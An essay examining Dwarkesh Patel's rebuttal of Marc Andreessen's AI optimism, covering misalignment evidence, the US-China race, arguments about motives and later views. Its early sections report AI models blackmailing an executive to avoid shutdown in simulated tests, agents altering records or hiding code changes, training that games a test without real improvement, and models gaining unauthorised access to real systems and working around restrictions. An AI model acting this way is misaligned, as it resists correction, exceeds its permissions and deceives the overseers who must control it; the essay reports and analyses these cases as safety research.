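In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. In one run it read internal emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic had designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves in an ordinary office. But the tests show that the model could behave in ways Anthropic had not intended.

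A year later, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), which examines how to train such behaviour away. They compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. In one, a model learned to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. Although the model wasn't practising how to resist temptation itself, this training cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories in which AIs behave well also helped.

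The researchers also tried the obvious method of training the models directly on cases like those in the test. The models' scores on that test improved, but their behaviour in separate audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test score would have thought the problem was solved.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that the company says newer models no longer do it. Andreessen's essay complains about newspapers that illustrate every AI story with a killer robot from the *Terminator* films. If Anthropic's explanation is correct, stories like that did some harm by showing models how an AI is supposed to behave. But it would also mean that the models learned to blackmail without anyone intending to teach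 them, which is strange if people control the technology.

Anthropic's researchers still consider the question open. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for its interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has also published case studies of newer failures, in which agents alter records or hide a change to code.

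Some failures have happened outside simulations. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. In October the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

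Andreessen could see all this as good news. Engineers looked for faults, found them, fixed several and published the ones they hadn't fixed, and hardly anybody got hurt. People made cars and aeroplanes safer in the same way, and it is a kind of control.

Patel was right on the narrow question, though. The company that built, owned and closely studied these models did not know what they would do. The July incidents began with an ordinary human mistake, as many industrial accidents do. Little harm followed, partly because the models were not trying to hide anything and people could read the records afterwards.

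So the disagreement is about whether finding and fixing faults will keep working. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, but that this will become unreliable once a system is smarter than its overseers. Its actions may then be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. If so, successful repairs to current models are weak evidence about future ones. Researchers may find better methods of oversight before then, but success with current models doesn't guarantee that they will.

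### The race with China

Andreessen thinks the West can't risk slowing down, even if people's control of AI is imperfect. He expects China to spread its AI wherever it runs 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or supplies popular apps such as TikTok. He therefore wants the West to drive AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

Andreessen's argument about China is precautionary. China has not achieved global dominance in AI, and nobody can run an experiment to see what would happen if it did, yet he wants governments to act anyway. Beijing has been open about its plans, as Andreessen would point out, but AI companies have also been fairly open about their test results. If it is reasonable to act on evidence of a danger before the disaster arrives, that applies to the dangers of AI itself as well as to China.

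Patel agrees that it would be bad for China to get ahead, but partly for a different reason. He writes that "a lot of the harm" would come from the fact that China would probably give "no consideration to alignment issues". So if an American company neglects alignment to win the race, it causes much of the harm it was racing to prevent.

One of Patel's readers called this completely backwards. The reader argued that China's government will accept only AI that conforms to its political agenda and enforces it, while companies in loosely regulated capitalist countries have little reason to do anything except get there first. The reader advised worrying that China will solve alignment.

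The reader is right about the motive, since a government that censors its newspapers will also want obedient AI. But wanting obedience doesn't produce it, and stopping a chatbot from discussing politics is much easier than making sure that a very capable agent does what you meant. If Beijing succeeds, the result could be the system of population control that Andreessen fears. Both dangers are real, and a faster race addresses only one of them.

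Chinese official sources have since given alignment more attention than Patel expected. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China's account of the talks was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

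A government can publish all of this without changing what its laboratories do. But it is now hard to argue that Beijing ignores the problem. If Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, they and the Americans face the same danger, and winning the race won't protect either country unless the winner can control what it has built.

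## Arguments about motives and the reception of the rebuttal

Andreessen devotes much of his answer on extinction to the people who fear it, offering several explanations for why they might say AI could kill everyone if it weren't true. Patel complains that Andreessen gives aphorisms instead of arguments. The complaint fits these passages well, since one of the explanations rests on an aphorism.

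### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain how some regulations win support. Baptists supported restrictions on alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers liked the restrictions because they removed legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The bootleggers are heads of AI companies, who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals.

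Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger.

This worry is reasonable. Three weeks before Andreessen's essay appeared, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI models, and companies that already employ many lawyers can get a licence more easily. But a danger can be real even if the law against it is bad. Andreessen writes that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right".

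Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough. Soon afterwards, he calls the fear of extinction unscientific and then questions the Baptists' motives too, which he says he normally wouldn't do. Jacobs notes that Andreessen had already called the bootleggers venal, so questioning motives can't be very unusual for him.

Andreessen begins with the guilt of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and agonised about it afterwards. The mathematician John von Neumann remarked that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin", and Andreessen thinks the same of AI developers who say they are frightened of AI. In his view, saying that their work might end the world lets them claim it is very important without seeming to boast. He advises readers to watch what these developers do, since they go on building AI.

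It is odd to build something you think might kill everyone. Many developers answer that somebody will build it anyway and that they will be more careful. That may be self-serving, but it is compatible with real fear. Some developers also stop building it. Hinton had left Google a month before the essay appeared. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives".

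Andreessen could reply that resigning publicly is an even more dramatic confession. But if he counts both staying and leaving as signs of vanity, it is fair to ask what would falsify his hypothesis.

Andreessen next says that AI safety has become a profession whose members are "paid to be doomers". Earlier in the essay he says the same of people at universities and think tanks, linking to a Stanford report. Jacobs followed the link and found researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. He calls the accusation "a plain old lie". Even when someone is paid to study the dangers of AI, the salary may not explain the belief, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply for the job.

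Finally, Andreessen says that "AI risk" has become a cult. He lists Californian precedents, including the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and mentions that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was until recently one of its donors. He then quotes Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation that will change everything, and adds bracketed notes to show that it fits.

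The cult label more or less fits, but it also fits Andreessen. He expects AI to transform society, cure all diseases and carry people to the stars, provided that its supporters defeat those who want to stop it. Even a real cult can be right about something, so its warnings are still worth checking.

Jacobs sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills us all, so he has no stake in defending the alleged cult. He still objects that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer the question of whether AI could kill us. He goes slightly too far in saying that Andreessen never seriously addresses that question, because Andreessen's claim that the fear is a category error and his demand for a testable hypothesis are arguments, even if they don't work.

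### When a motive matters

Suppose a used-car dealer tells you that a car is sound. If you have only his word for it, his motive matters a great deal. You can work out how much his word is worth:

odds after he speaks = odds before × P(he says "sound" | it is sound) / P(he says "sound" | it isn't)

Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the car is sound. An honest but fallible dealer calls 90% of sound cars sound, and 30% of bad ones. If he calls this car sound, you should put the odds that it is at three to one, or 75%. If a dealer's motive leads him to call every car sound, his word is no evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 50%.

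Now suppose the dealer gives you the keys and the name of a mechanic, and the mechanic finds nothing wrong. You no longer depend on the dealer's word, so it hardly matters that he wants your money. Similarly, an argument is good if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, even if a cultist was paid to come up with it.

The debate about AI contains both kinds of claim. Franzen also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. That figure is testimony, so it is reasonable to ask what Hubinger knows and what he stands to gain. Other researchers with access to a similar model can, however, repeat the experiments on o3 and its grader. Motives still matter a little there, since most readers have to trust that the original researchers reported their results honestly.

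One of Patel's readers cited the many experts who consider AI a serious risk. Another reader, a sceptic, replied that some of those experts have a financial interest in regulation that would preserve their lead. Questioning motives is a fair reply to an appeal to authority, though this objection doesn't apply to experts who have no lead to protect.

People well outside Andreessen's circle have since supported the bootlegger charge. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of an AI apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get incredibly rich. X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also suspect that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow AI down, but add that dismissing the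 danger could be catastrophic. They are right to separate the executives' motives from the question of whether AI is dangerous, because someone who discounts everything the executives say is left with their earlier view, which need not be that AI is safe.

### Andreessen's own investments

Andreessen earns his living from AI too. TIME reports, citing The Information, that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. These investments totalled hundreds of millions of dollars and included OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbots with personalities. He also campaigned against regulation that might constrain such companies. Disconnect, a technology blog, pointed out that his firm had been one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency, and that he had a new story to tell now that the crypto boom was over. One of Patel's readers, apologising for the ad hominem, suspected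 that Andreessen's essay was "a shill for his investments".

By Andreessen's own standard, his statements "should be processed appropriately". Readers may discount his assurances that AI will be kind, or that everyone in the Bay Area can see the cult, because he is asking them to take his word. But his argument about jobs comes from economics textbooks, and any flaws in it would still be flaws if the writer had nothing to gain.

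Andreessen's interests also conflict. A cartel of licensed AI companies would probably help his stake in OpenAI but hurt most of the startups he has backed. He may also have invested in AI because he already believed in it, just as someone may take a job in AI safety because they were already worried. If he wants others to accept that explanation for his investments, he should accept it for the people he calls doomers.

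### How readers received the rebuttal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI and is very worried about extinction, had considered answering Andreessen point by point but decided it would be extremely hard to do without ranting. He wrote that Patel had produced a "more polite point-by-point rebuttal" than he would have managed. He thought that Patel had overlooked some obvious replies and that some of the ones he made missed the mark, but that others were "highly effective" at showing how Andreessen contradicts himself. Mowshowitz didn't say which were which, though the Wuhan example is a reasonable candidate for a reply that missed and Chernobyl for one that worked.

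According to Mowshowitz, Andreessen quickly blocked Patel on Twitter. Mowshowitz had expected this, because Andreessen was known for blocking people over a single tweet. In 2021 Andreessen blocked Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, after Dorsey criticised venture capital and Andreessen's firm in particular (Thier, 2021, *Marc Andreessen blocks Jack Dorsey after Web3 spat with Elon Musk*). Since Andreessen blocks people so readily, the block is weak evidence of what he thought of Patel's arguments. He appears never to have answered Patel by name.

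Patel's readers were divided. Several were delighted, and one praised his "bullet proof counter arguments". Another compared Andreessen's optimism to the early hope that the internet would make everyone well informed, and asked who still believes that. Sceptics attacked Patel's reasoning about goals, scaling and the law, often at length.

A third group agreed with Patel but thought he had wasted his time. One reader who works in AI safety called Andreessen "a deeply unserious thinker" outside technology investing and advised against engaging with him. Another told Patel that he had mistaken the purpose of Andreessen's essay and was "playing rational checkers". These readers focused on Andreessen's seriousness and motives more than his arguments, roughly as he had done with the doomers.

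One reader defended Andreessen on this point, saying that Andreessen doesn't argue with AI safety people because he considers them a religious cult. In the reader's view, you can't argue with a cult or ban it, so you can only warn the public and hope that its members drift away. Someone replied that even if everyone who fears AI belongs to a cult, you still have to show that AI won't kill us.

Other investors also disagreed with Andreessen. Point Nine is a venture capital firm that also invests in AI startups. Its article *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agrees completely with Andreessen about the benefits, but complains that the rest of his essay is "riddled with ad hominem arguments". The writer would "genuinely LOVE" to hear a good counterargument to the worry about alignment, but found only Andreessen's sentence saying that AI has no goals because it isn't alive.

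This is a weaker argument than Patel's reply. The writer lists eminent people who are worried, such as Hinton and Stephen Hawking, and retells the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. He mocks the sentence about goals without saying which of its assumptions are false. But he has much the same financial interest as Andreessen and reached the opposite conclusion about the danger, so investing in AI doesn't determine what a person will believe about it.

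### The Dial of Progress

Another reason Mowshowitz didn't write his own rebuttal was that Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen had both published arguments about AI that struck him as bizarrely poor for such intelligent people. In his essay "The Dial of Progress", he tried to explain why they had made such arguments.

Someone might believe that public debate can't handle nuance, so people can't call for more housing, energy and medicine while also calling for a narrow exception for AI that might kill everyone. On this view, any talk of danger makes a society less willing to let people build anything, and the resulting AI rules protect established companies without preventing extinction. A person who believes this will promote progress as loudly as possible and won't much care whether each of his arguments is sound.

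Mowshowitz compares this to the Covid pandemic, when people mostly fought over whether to have more restrictions or fewer and paid too little attention to which restrictions worked. He thinks there is some truth in the idea of a single dial, and would turn it up himself. He proposes a trade in which people who worry about extinction would campaign harder for housing, energy and other kinds of progress. In return, the enthusiasts would privately support narrow measures against extinction, or at least stop making bad arguments against them in public.

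If the theory is right, a point-by-point rebuttal is misdirected, because Andreessen never meant his points to withstand scrutiny. But the theory is itself a guess about motives. It is kinder than calling someone a cultist or a bootlegger, since it credits Andreessen with wanting good things for humanity, though it is also harsher in implying that he says things he doesn't believe. Mowshowitz admits that the theory is incomplete.

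Patel's readers had simpler explanations. One thought Andreessen and Cowen were engaged in ordinary motivated reasoning and had settled on their conclusions before they looked at the arguments. Another asked why Andreessen opposes new building near his own home if he cares so much about building, and suspected that he writes to attract startups and investors to his firm.

Others doubted that there is only one dial. One reader noted that most people want strict controls on superweapons and don't see that as opposing progress. Another argued that the pandemic debate became crude because the authorities assumed the public couldn't cope with detail. Officials said masks didn't work when they could have said that masks were scarce and hospitals needed them most. On this view, people who simplify for the public's benefit help create the single dial they complain about.

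Even if Mowshowitz is right about Andreessen's motives, Patel's reply was worth writing, because many people took the essay's arguments at face value and could use an answer to them.

### What both men have said since

Andreessen has not changed his view. Shortly after the essay appeared, he defended it in a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation with a partner at his firm in which he called fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. a16z re-released the recording in January 2026. Later that year he told Girishankar that infrastructure as well as regulation was holding AI back.

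In 2025, Patel appeared on the firm's podcast in the episode *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy*, where he and the economist Noah Smith discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the host, Erik Torenberg. According to excerpts published by CEOInterviews, Patel said that AGI is less like the nuclear bomb than like the industrial revolution, a broad process of growth and automation.

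That sounds like something Andreessen might say, but Patel was still worried. In another excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, he says his main fear is "the AI playing us off each other". He recalls that the East India Company set Indian provinces against one another until it controlled India, and that a few hundred conquistadors took over an empire of 10 million people.

The analogy is imperfect because the conquistadors worked together and wanted to conquer, and it isn't obvious that AI systems would do either. But it does suggest a problem with Andreessen's plan for beating China. The East India Company succeeded because its opponents feared one another more than they feared the Company. Two governments that each think "we win, they lose" would be in a similar position to those opponents.

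Patel has changed his mind on at least one question. In 2023 he thought that people overstated the risk of inequality. According to the profile that accompanies the excerpt, he has since said that he is "a very libertarian person by inclination" but that capital replacing labour "justifies a huge amount of redistribution". He also worries that AI will make authoritarian surveillance much more efficient. He thinks future AI systems will need values of their own, and that people should settle those values at a kind of constitutional convention.

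Since September 2026, Patel's podcast has often returned to the subject of his rebuttal. In *Noam Brown* (2026), he and his guest discussed how anyone will know that AI models are aligned before the models start improving themselves. In November he interviewed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and had just joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can.

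These are Christiano's estimates, and Patel doesn't say that he shares them. Later that month, Patel brought together two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, expecting a debate. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that he was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both thought that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.
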